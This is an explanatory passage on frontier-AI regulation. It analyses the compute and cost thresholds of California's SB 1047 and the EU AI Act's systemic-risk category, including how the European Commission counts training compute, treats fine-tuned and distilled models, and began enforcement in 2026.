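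The words "in 2024" fix the date of comparison, which the Bletchley Declaration's "today's most advanced models" left unclear. The category would therefore have grown as models trained with less compute reached the 2024 standard. The drafters seem to have been unsure whether they wanted a fixed date. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) records in a footnote that the words had stayed in the March version by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them, yet they were in the text that the Senate passed two months later. If the leading models of 2024 had used only 10^25 operations, someone would also have had to guess how well a model above the 10^26 threshold would have scored that year.

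Wiener dropped the wording in early June. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared that the law would come to cover smaller models and developers as the technology spread. Wiener had promised from the start that startups with less powerful models would be exempt. Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* reported that he told a town hall meeting he was interested only in the "absolute largest models". The $100 million test made that promise easy to check, because few companies that can spend that much on computing for one model are small.

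Some of the bill's supporters were dismayed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, pointed out that a model now had to meet both tests in the definition, when either had been enough before, so the law would cover fewer models over time instead of more. He also thought the draft already protected harmless models through its "limited duty exemption", which excused developers from most of the duties if they could rule out dangerous abilities. But he expected the change to have only a modest practical effect, since the leading companies would soon spend far more than $100 million on each of their largest models.

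Both sides had a point. Under the May text, if a startup's ordinary product in 2028 performed as well as a very large model from 2024, the startup might have had to prove that the product was harmless. Under the final text, a company that kept its costs low enough could build a model as dangerous as any in 2024 and have no duties under the bill.

### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, which changes its weights. A law that applies to whoever trained the original model has to specify who is responsible for the fine-tuned version. Under SB 1047, a fine-tuned version of a covered model became a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning then became the new model's developer and took on the duties. Below that level, the original developer was meant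 to remain responsible. The bill called unmodified copies and lightly modified versions "covered model derivatives".

An earlier version, from June, treated a fine-tuned model as separate if the fine-tuning took more than 25 per cent of the original training compute. Developers would have had to tell others how much compute they had used so that those others could calculate the threshold. A fixed number avoids this, but it becomes a smaller share of the original compute as models grow. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 is 30 per cent of the original training compute, and for one trained with 10^27 it is 3 per cent.

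The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) identified a more serious problem, which was that fine-tuning can change how a model behaves with very little compute. According to leaked, unconfirmed figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI had said that its models began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The original developer would have remained responsible for the model's safety while other people added up to nearly a third as much training again, and the committee doubted that any developer could ensure safety under those conditions.

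Wiener added the $10 million minimum in August to reassure people who build on freely downloadable models. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary from the bill's supporters, explains that anyone who spent less than that amount on fine-tuning would have no obligations. But if 10^26 operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, so the minimum would have made no difference until prices fell by two thirds.

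The amendment also seems to have left a gap, because the clause on fine-tuned derivatives included the same condition that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a version fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, although cheap fine-tuning was what had worried the committee. This was probably a drafting mistake, and a court might have read the clause more sensibly.

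### Who could change the numbers

The bill allowed California's Government Operations Agency to set new compute thresholds for original training and fine-tuning from January 2027. The agency had to revise them every year, considering the compute used for models judged likely to cause critical harm, similar federal thresholds, and comments from industry, academics and others. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each change. If the agency set no new thresholds, those in the bill stayed in force.

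The California agency had much narrower power than Biden's order gave the Secretary of Commerce, who could choose any technical conditions. The agency could change two numbers, but it could not replace compute with another measure or change the dollar amounts.

Because of that last limit, the agency could make the law cover fewer models by raising the compute threshold, but it could hardly make the law cover more by lowering it. The Assembly committee wanted the agency to be able to respond if a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to be capable of critical harm. But at 2024 prices such a model cost around $10 million to train, so it would have stayed outside the law even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25. The committee acknowledged part of this problem when it noted that the legislature might have to lower the cost test if dangerous models became cheap.

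### Newsom's veto and the reply to it

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and accepted that the state might have to act alone, but he objected to the bill's definition. He argued that concentrating on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

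The usual reply, which Heim and Koessler make, is that a compute threshold is only a first filter and that a later assessment measures the risk. The Assembly committee had argued much the same in June, stressing that the bill did not ban models above the threshold. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, but could release them except in extreme cases. Newsom wanted the state to consider whether to evaluate "the system's actual risks" regardless of size, but someone has to decide which of the many thousands of models to evaluate, and developers at least know a model's compute in advance.

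This only partly answers the point about small models. The later assessment can clear harmless models that the filter lets through, but nobody has a duty to assess dangerous models that it keeps out. Biden's order had partly met this objection by setting a lower threshold for biology. SB 1047 had no equivalent, and its $100 million test would have made one useless, since 10^23 operations cost only about $100,000. The similar-performance wording would have covered some efficient general-purpose models, but probably not a narrow biological model, which would do badly on benchmarks of general ability. Newsom was right about this gap in the final bill, though the changes that created it were largely concessions to people who thought the bill covered too much.

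Newsom's point about the setting of use is weaker. The setting matters a great deal for harms such as a wrong diagnosis in a hospital or an unfair loan decision by a bank, but SB 1047 dealt with a different kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will not be using the model in a setting that a regulator has approved, and a thief who copies the weights can use them anywhere. The bill also would not have put strict standards on every trivial use. A shop that built a customer-service chatbot on a covered model would have had no developer's duties unless it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. Newsom's complaint does hold for the company that trained the model, which would have had those duties even if all its customers were shops.

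How well the reply works also depends on what happens to a model after the filter. Under Biden's order, a company above the threshold had to send the government information, which is a small burden if its model is harmless. SB 1047 required more. Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* describes most of its requirements as having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it, but the bill also required a shutdown capability and yearly audits. The spring drafts exempted a developer from most duties if it could show that its model was not dangerous. The Assembly committee removed that exemption in June, so under the final bill the developer of a model that passed every safety test still needed a protocol, an auditor and an annual review. "First filter" fairly describes the threshold in Biden's order and in the early drafts of SB 1047, but by the time the bill reached Newsom, its threshold was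 closer to a permanent classification.

Newsom had also objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, and he commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* to provide one. Wiener later introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

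## The EU AI Act's category of models with systemic risk, 2024

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It calls the most advanced models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A company that puts such a model on the European market must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act defines the category by what a model can do and uses training compute only as evidence. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is capable enough to qualify, unless its provider, the company that developed it or had it developed, shows otherwise.

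The European Commission, the EU's executive, publishes the Act online article by article. *Article 3* defines the Act's terms, *Article 51* sets the conditions for the category, and *Article 52* sets out the procedure for applying them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed other parts of the Act but left the threshold at 10^25.

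### How the category arose

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added one during the negotiations. They disagreed about how strict it should be. Parliament's position of June 2023 put duties on every provider of a foundation model, while France, Germany and Italy argued that November for codes of conduct. In December, the negotiators settled on documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models, with further duties for those with systemic risk.

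The Act gives no calculation for the figure of 10^25. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, calls only for "an initial threshold". In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies.

The 10^25 threshold suited that purpose at the time. Heim and Koessler estimate that the leading models of mid-2024 were above 10^25 operations but below the 10^26 in Biden's order, which was signed about six weeks before the EU deal. A threshold of 10^24 would by now cover even the small Qwen3-8B. The Commission estimated that training a model at the 10^25 threshold would cost tens of millions of euros, well above the roughly $7 million that Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental prices imply. At either cost, few companies would have crossed the threshold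 by accident.

### The three definitions

Article 3 requires a general-purpose AI model to display "significant generality", perform a wide range of tasks competently, and be suitable for use in many products. The definition applies regardless of how the model is distributed, whether anyone can download it or customers use it through an online service.

"Significant generality" is vague, so the EU has added two rough guides. Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a compute figure of 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold, for models that generate language, or images or video from text. A model that produces only images can count as general-purpose because images have so many uses.

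"High-impact capabilities" are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is close to the Bletchley wording, but the Act adds "recorded" and omits "today's". "Recorded" suggests a comparison with measured and documented capabilities, so a secret model probably would not raise the standard. The Commission refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time" and expects the category's membership to change as the technology advances and society adapts to it.

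The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on a model. The impact may come from how widely people use the model, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's examples include easier development of biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation. Unlike SB 1047, the Act sets no minimum level of damage, and its definition includes some of the everyday harms that critics of the word "frontier" accuse governments of neglecting.

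### Capability as the test, compute as the evidence

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the category if either of these conditions holds:

- it has high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks (standard tests);
- the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities.

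Neither condition sets a numerical threshold. Under the next paragraph of the article, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. That total includes the main training run and other work such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Recital 111 describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

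SB 1047 defined covered models by compute and cost, so a model above both thresholds stayed covered however badly it performed. In the EU AI Act, compute above the threshold only creates a presumption, which the provider can contest. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, is presumed to be in the category, but Meta could argue that newer models are far more capable. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold, would still meet the capability condition if it equalled the best in the world, and its provider would have to report it to the Commission.

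That second case is hard to apply without an agreed way of measuring capability. A report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, proposes one. It applies principal component analysis to the scores of many models on a varied set of benchmarks. This statistical method finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences among the models. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in programming and science, one combined score can replace dozens of separate ones. A regulator could then rank the models by that score, though it would still have to choose the benchmarks and the margin.

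The Commission's published answers call the capability condition in Article 51 the "compute threshold condition". That name is inaccurate, but for now most models probably do enter the category by crossing the compute threshold.

### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The duty can begin before training, since a developer can estimate the compute from its plans. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), which Heim co-wrote for the Commission's research service, proposes that providers notify the Commission when they commit computing resources to pre-training. It also calls for guidance on how certain a provider must be that its model will exceed the threshold.

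A provider's notification may include arguments against classification. Article 52 allows these to succeed "exceptionally", where a model's specific characteristics mean that it does not present systemic risks. The Commission interprets this to mean that a provider can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. For example, an image generator trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might be among the best at producing pictures but be no use for planning a cyberattack.

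Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the compute threshold, so a cautious company will comply while it waits for the decision.

The rebuttal is also hard to prepare. A company that notifies before training has no model to test and can only predict that it will turn out weak or harmless. Later it can run tests, but it also needs reliable results for its competitors' best models. Still, it makes sense to put the burden on the provider, because it has the model and training records that the Commission at first lacks.

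The Commission may designate an unreported model as having systemic risk once it learns of it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act against providers. According to *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, examine a model, require safety measures, have a model withdrawn from the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission did not name the recipients, although Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

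### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can decide to place a model in the category, even if the model is below the compute threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement under the Act. The panel can issue an alert about a model that seems to pose a concrete risk across the EU.

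Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria for it to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens;
- the training compute, or related quantities such as the cost, duration or energy use of training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's ability to learn new tasks, its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use;
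- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the law presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU;
- the number of registered end users.

The criteria have no fixed weights, and Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". In guidance on AI agents, the European Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A model of modest size could therefore fall into the category because it can carry out long tasks without supervision.

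The criteria on users extend the category furthest from the usual idea of frontier AI. Suppose a company trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the threshold, and the model is well behind the leading ones in ability. If 12,000 European businesses register to use it, the law presumes that it has a high impact on the market. That presumption covers only one of the seven criteria, but the Commission could weigh it with the others and designate the model.

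Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, cite bias as a reason to treat a popular but mediocre model like a very advanced one. Chat assistants influence what information people see and how it is framed. Even a model that isn't advanced can have a slight political slant, which hardly matters in one conversation but could shift public opinion across millions of users. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think the harms from it, though less severe than those feared from frontier models, are almost certainly happening already.

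The number of registered business users is a poor measure of this risk, because one business may be a single programmer while another runs an app with a million users. Röttger and colleagues propose that companies offering access to a model report each month how many people send it more than a set number of requests. The regulator would add up each model's figures across all the companies that offer it. The totals would cover freely downloadable models, whose developers may have no registered users. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require such reports.

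A provider designated for its reach could argue that popularity alone cannot create a systemic risk in the legal sense. Article 3 limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and a mediocre model has no such capabilities. The Commission could reply that Article 51 refers to "capabilities or an impact", and that Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high capability. The Commission's reply seems stronger, because otherwise the words "or an impact" would add very little meaning, but only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point.

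Designating a model because of its reach may be unwise even if it is lawful. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that it would burden more companies and could draw attention away from the dangers of frontier models. Some of the resulting duties would also be irrelevant, since protecting a model's weights from theft does not reduce its biases. User numbers can change within weeks, but a designated provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reassess its model, and must then give new reasons.

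Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's account of its supervision up to August 2026 describes information from providers and technical discussions with them, but does not mention designating any model.

### What falls outside the category

The category excludes narrow models, because both routes into it start from a general-purpose model. A system like AlphaFold is therefore excluded however much compute is used to train it. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but only as inputs or outputs of a model that is already general-purpose. The Bletchley Declaration included some narrow AI, and Biden's order had a separate threshold for biological models, but the EU category has no equivalent of either. Newsom's objection that small, specialised models may be just as dangerous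 therefore also applies to the EU category.

The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that Article 2(8) excludes such models from the whole Act. The Commission nevertheless says that providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A literal reading of the exclusion would undercut the duty to notify before training ends, since a model still in development would not yet legally be a general-purpose AI model.

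A company might also keep its best model for its own use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider places a model on the market if it builds the model into its own AI system and then sells that system or puts it into service. An exception covers purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that uses a very capable unreleased model in its own business may therefore have the full duties, while one still studying a similar prototype does not. The boundary between using and studying a model is not obvious, especially at a company whose business is AI research.

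A different part of the Act covers harms from particular applications. If an employer uses an ordinary model to reject job applicants unfairly, the relevant rules are those for high-risk AI systems, which depend on how the model is used, not how advanced it is. Under the Digital Omnibus, the rules for such uses apply from 2 December 2027. Because the EU has separate rules for models and their uses, its definition of advanced models does not have to cover both.

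Open-source models can be in the category. For models outside it, a provider is exempt from several duties if it releases the model free of charge under a free licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and instructions for use. The provider does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, so an open-source provider whose model crosses 10^25 training operations loses them and takes on the additional duties at once. A practical reason for this strictness is that a provider cannot take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

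### Changing the threshold

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers in an existing law and that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can change the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators of capability. If compute stopped being a useful indicator of capability, the capability condition would still apply, so the EU is less exposed to the problem LawAI saw in the old supercomputer controls.

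The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold, but does not specify whether it should go up or down. That depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues recommend using it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which means raising it as the leading companies train with more compute. If the purpose were to keep track of every model with a certain dangerous ability, better algorithms would be a reason to lower it, but Erben and colleagues think compute is poorly suited to that purpose. The Act's comparison with "the most advanced" models also fits better with picking out the leading models.

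The Commission has mostly been under pressure to raise the 10^25 threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months.

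The threshold in the Commission's published text was still 10^25 floating-point operations on 23 November 2026. While it stays there, a provider whose model passes it without being among the best has to argue individually to the Commission that the model doesn't belong in the category.

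## How the European Commission counts compute and treats modified models, 2025 and 2026

The EU AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 training operations but only roughly describes which operations to count. It also leaves open who is responsible for a model that one company trains and another changes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address both questions. The Commission published them on 18 July, two weeks before the duties on general-purpose models took effect.

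The guidelines are not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission has misread it. Most providers will probably follow the guidelines anyway, because the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and intends to base its enforcement on them. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines without new legislation.

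### The 10^23 test for a general-purpose model

A company first has to determine whether its model is general-purpose. The European Commission's "indicative criterion" for this has two parts. The model's training compute must exceed 10^23 operations, and the model must be able to generate language, as text (including computer code) or speech, or produce images or video from text.

The threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations comes from the Act's rough guide of a billion parameters. To convert this to compute, the Commission estimated the compute used to train eight unnamed models of about that size. Seven of the estimates fell between 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^23. The other model had 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which put it below the threshold at 7.5 × 10^22. A model with 600 million parameters was above the threshold because its developer had used 36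 trillion tokens.

The Commission's consultation draft had suggested a lower figure, 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smaller models among its original examples were academic or non-profit research projects, which the Act was not meant to cover. The higher figure still covers many models. The Stack, a technology news site, cited a count by the research institute Epoch AI of at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be.

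The Commission included language in its test because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. A chess program or a weather model fails this part of the test even if it was trained with 10^24 operations.

Some narrow models pass both parts of the test. One of the guidelines' examples is a model that transcribes speech, trained with 10^24 operations. Its compute is ten times the threshold and it generates text, but it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it can do well. The same goes for a music generator that sings lyrics. Conversely, a model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Commission does not specify how many tasks make a wide range, though it may use benchmarks for this in future.

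### What counts towards the total

The European Commission has developers count compute differently for its two thresholds. For the 10^23 threshold, they count only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

Pre-training and fine-tuning both change the parameters, so they count under either method. The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model, counts only towards the 10^25 threshold, and only if the data is not publicly accessible. The developer must also count the compute for data it generated but discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts.

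This can make a large difference. By the rule of thumb given earlier, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. If a model generates 100 samples of equal length and is then trained on 10 of them, generating the samples takes more than three times as much compute as the training.

The counting rules do not name reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that scored well. The compute for those adjustments counts because they are parameter updates. The attempts are probably private synthetic data, in which case the compute for generating them counts too, including for attempts that failed.

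A developer may leave out the compute used for:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell from other public data;
- evaluations, red-teaming and other tests that do not improve the model;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them;
- training auxiliary models, such as the "reward models" that score attempts in reinforcement learning;
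- training the parent model in distillation;
- repeating calculations during training to save memory.

The exclusion for research leaves developers some room for judgement. A developer that tries five ways of generating data and uses only the best could call the other four failed experiments and exclude them, or treat all five as one effort and count everything. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* had warned about this loophole. But counting all research would also be difficult, because a lesson from one experiment may improve a dozen later models, and there is no obvious way to divide the compute among them.

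### Estimating the compute

Providers can use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. They must document their method and assumptions. The European Commission describes two methods.

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran in seconds, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the eight models, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. At 300 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation, that is about 1.1 × 10^23 operations.

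The architecture method calculates compute from the model's design, multiplying the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. For ordinary large language models, the Commission accepts the formula of six operations per parameter per token. Every operation counts equally, whether the chip uses high-precision or low-precision numbers.

The 30 per cent margin matters mainly near the threshold. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The Commission asks for two significant figures in a notification, such as 2.3 × 10^25, even though a 30 per cent margin means the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25.

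### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

For a company modifying a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for becoming a provider is 2 × 10^25. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^24 operations has no provider's duties, but one that uses 2.5 × 10^25 becomes the provider of a new model. The Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities because the original had them, so the company must notify the Commission and take on the full duties for systemic risk. If the original model is outside the systemic-risk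 category, the new provider has lighter duties and need only document the modification and the new data.

California's SB 1047 started with a similar ratio, 25 per cent, and ended with a fixed number. The Commission preferred a ratio because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. Fine-tuning on the same data takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times as many parameters, so the same change could exceed a fixed threshold on a large model but not on a small one.

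To apply a ratio, the modifier must know how much compute the original took, and developers often keep that secret. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for an original with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For the model in the example, this lowers the cutoff from 2 × 10^25 to a sixth of that. A developer's customers can therefore have duties that they would not have if the developer had disclosed the figure.

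The rules also seem to leave a gap just below the 10^25 threshold. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, enough for the presumption of high-impact capabilities. But the addition is less than a third of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the indicator, and the first company's model never crossed the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

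A more basic objection is that compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. The Assembly committee pointed out in the debate on SB 1047 that fine-tuning on a hundred examples can change a model's behaviour. Someone who strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable model could greatly increase its risk with far less than a third of its original training compute. The wording about a significant change in systemic risk would cover this, but the European Commission says in its published answers that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of that compute.

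The Commission justifies the rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should account for smaller modifications in its own risk assessment. That division of work is reasonable for easily predicted changes, such as the removal of safeguards, and it spares thousands of small firms from duties that few of them could carry out. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule mainly forward-looking.

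### Distilled and compressed versions

Developers often make a smaller or cheaper version of a large model. In quantisation, they store the parameters at lower precision so the model needs less memory. In distillation, they train a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, so it gains some of the larger model's abilities at lower cost.

The European Commission counts the compute that went into a model's weights towards any new version that reuses them. A quantised copy of a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations therefore counts as having used at least 6 × 10^25, even if the compression took minutes. If developers merge two models by averaging their weights, and each model took 6 × 10^24 operations, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25. This puts it above the threshold, although neither original was.

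A distilled model's total does not include its parent's training compute if the distilled model starts from fresh weights. The compute used to run the parent to generate training data still seems to count, because the output is private synthetic data. Suppose the 6 × 10^25 model has 400 billion parameters and generates 2 trillion tokens for a 30-billion-parameter student. Generating the tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, and training the student on them takes about 3.6 × 10^23. The student's total is roughly 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold.

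Leaving out the parent model's compute is practical, because a company that distils another developer's model may not know how the parent was trained. Many students are also far weaker than their parents, so counting the parent's compute would put many minor models into the category. But leaving it out means that a student can be much more capable than its compute suggests. A student that matched the most advanced models would still belong in the category under the Act's capability condition, though someone would have to test it to find out whether it did.

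The rules may apply differently when a company distils its own model. The Commission uses the word "model" broadly, to include everything the provider does to a model after its large pre-training run. It lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A small version of a company's flagship might therefore count as part of the flagship, and the company would have the same duties for it, regardless of how much compute the small version itself used. If the small version had its own large pre-training run, the company could argue that it is a separate model. The guidelines do not clearly resolve this, although many companies sell small versions of their best models.

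### The lifecycle and early notification

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, excluding any smaller experimental runs before it. Later training by the same provider continues the same lifecycle, even after release, so an update does not normally create a new model. Throughout the lifecycle, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model against theft.

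These duties begin during training, so the Commission needs to know about the model early. In its guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate their cumulative compute before the large run begins, including compute for the fine-tuning and synthetic data they plan for later. If the estimate is above 10^25, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission. Erben and colleagues had called for guidance on how certain a provider must be that its model will cross the threshold, and the Commission requires that crossing it be "reasonably likely".

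A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep checking the model's compute. A model released at 9 × 10^24 operations would cross the threshold if its provider later used another 2 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The Commission expects monitoring throughout the model's lifecycle, even though Recital 111 refers to work done "prior to deployment".

A provider that notifies early can support its arguments against classification with forecasts, such as benchmark scores predicted from smaller models. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission reasons that a dangerous model with good safeguards still presents the risk, and that safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties. The Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument should be easier to make at 1.2 × 10^25 than at 10^26.

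The Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle also affects deadlines. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline throughout a model's lifecycle. A company that keeps improving an old model therefore seems to keep the later deadline, while a competitor that pre-trains a new one has to comply at once.

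### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission probably sent its first requests for information under its new powers on 24 August 2026. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and his firm represents providers in dealings with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Mondaq gives 29 August instead. The requests went to leading developers, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

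One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and the training data summaries that providers must publish. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties, so the AI Office must have had at least a working idea of which providers those were.

Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that more than thirty companies received the Commission's requests for information, while Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests alone. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing the replies by October and that the companies it had asked included Chinese ones. The requests did not mean that the Commission had found any violation.

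The main public argument about scope has been over unreleased models. Boursorama linked the requests to the summer's incidents, which happened while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing models. The guidelines confirm that some internal uses count as placing a model on the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that the Act does not apply to a model they have never sold.

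A developer outside the EU can avoid becoming a model's provider by clearly excluding the model's use on the EU market. If another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there anyway, that company becomes the provider and may be responsible for a training run it had no part in.

The Commission has continued to ask about the incidents. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In an open letter to EU leaders, also described in the newsletter, several civil society groups point out that the heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify those claims, including claims about compute.

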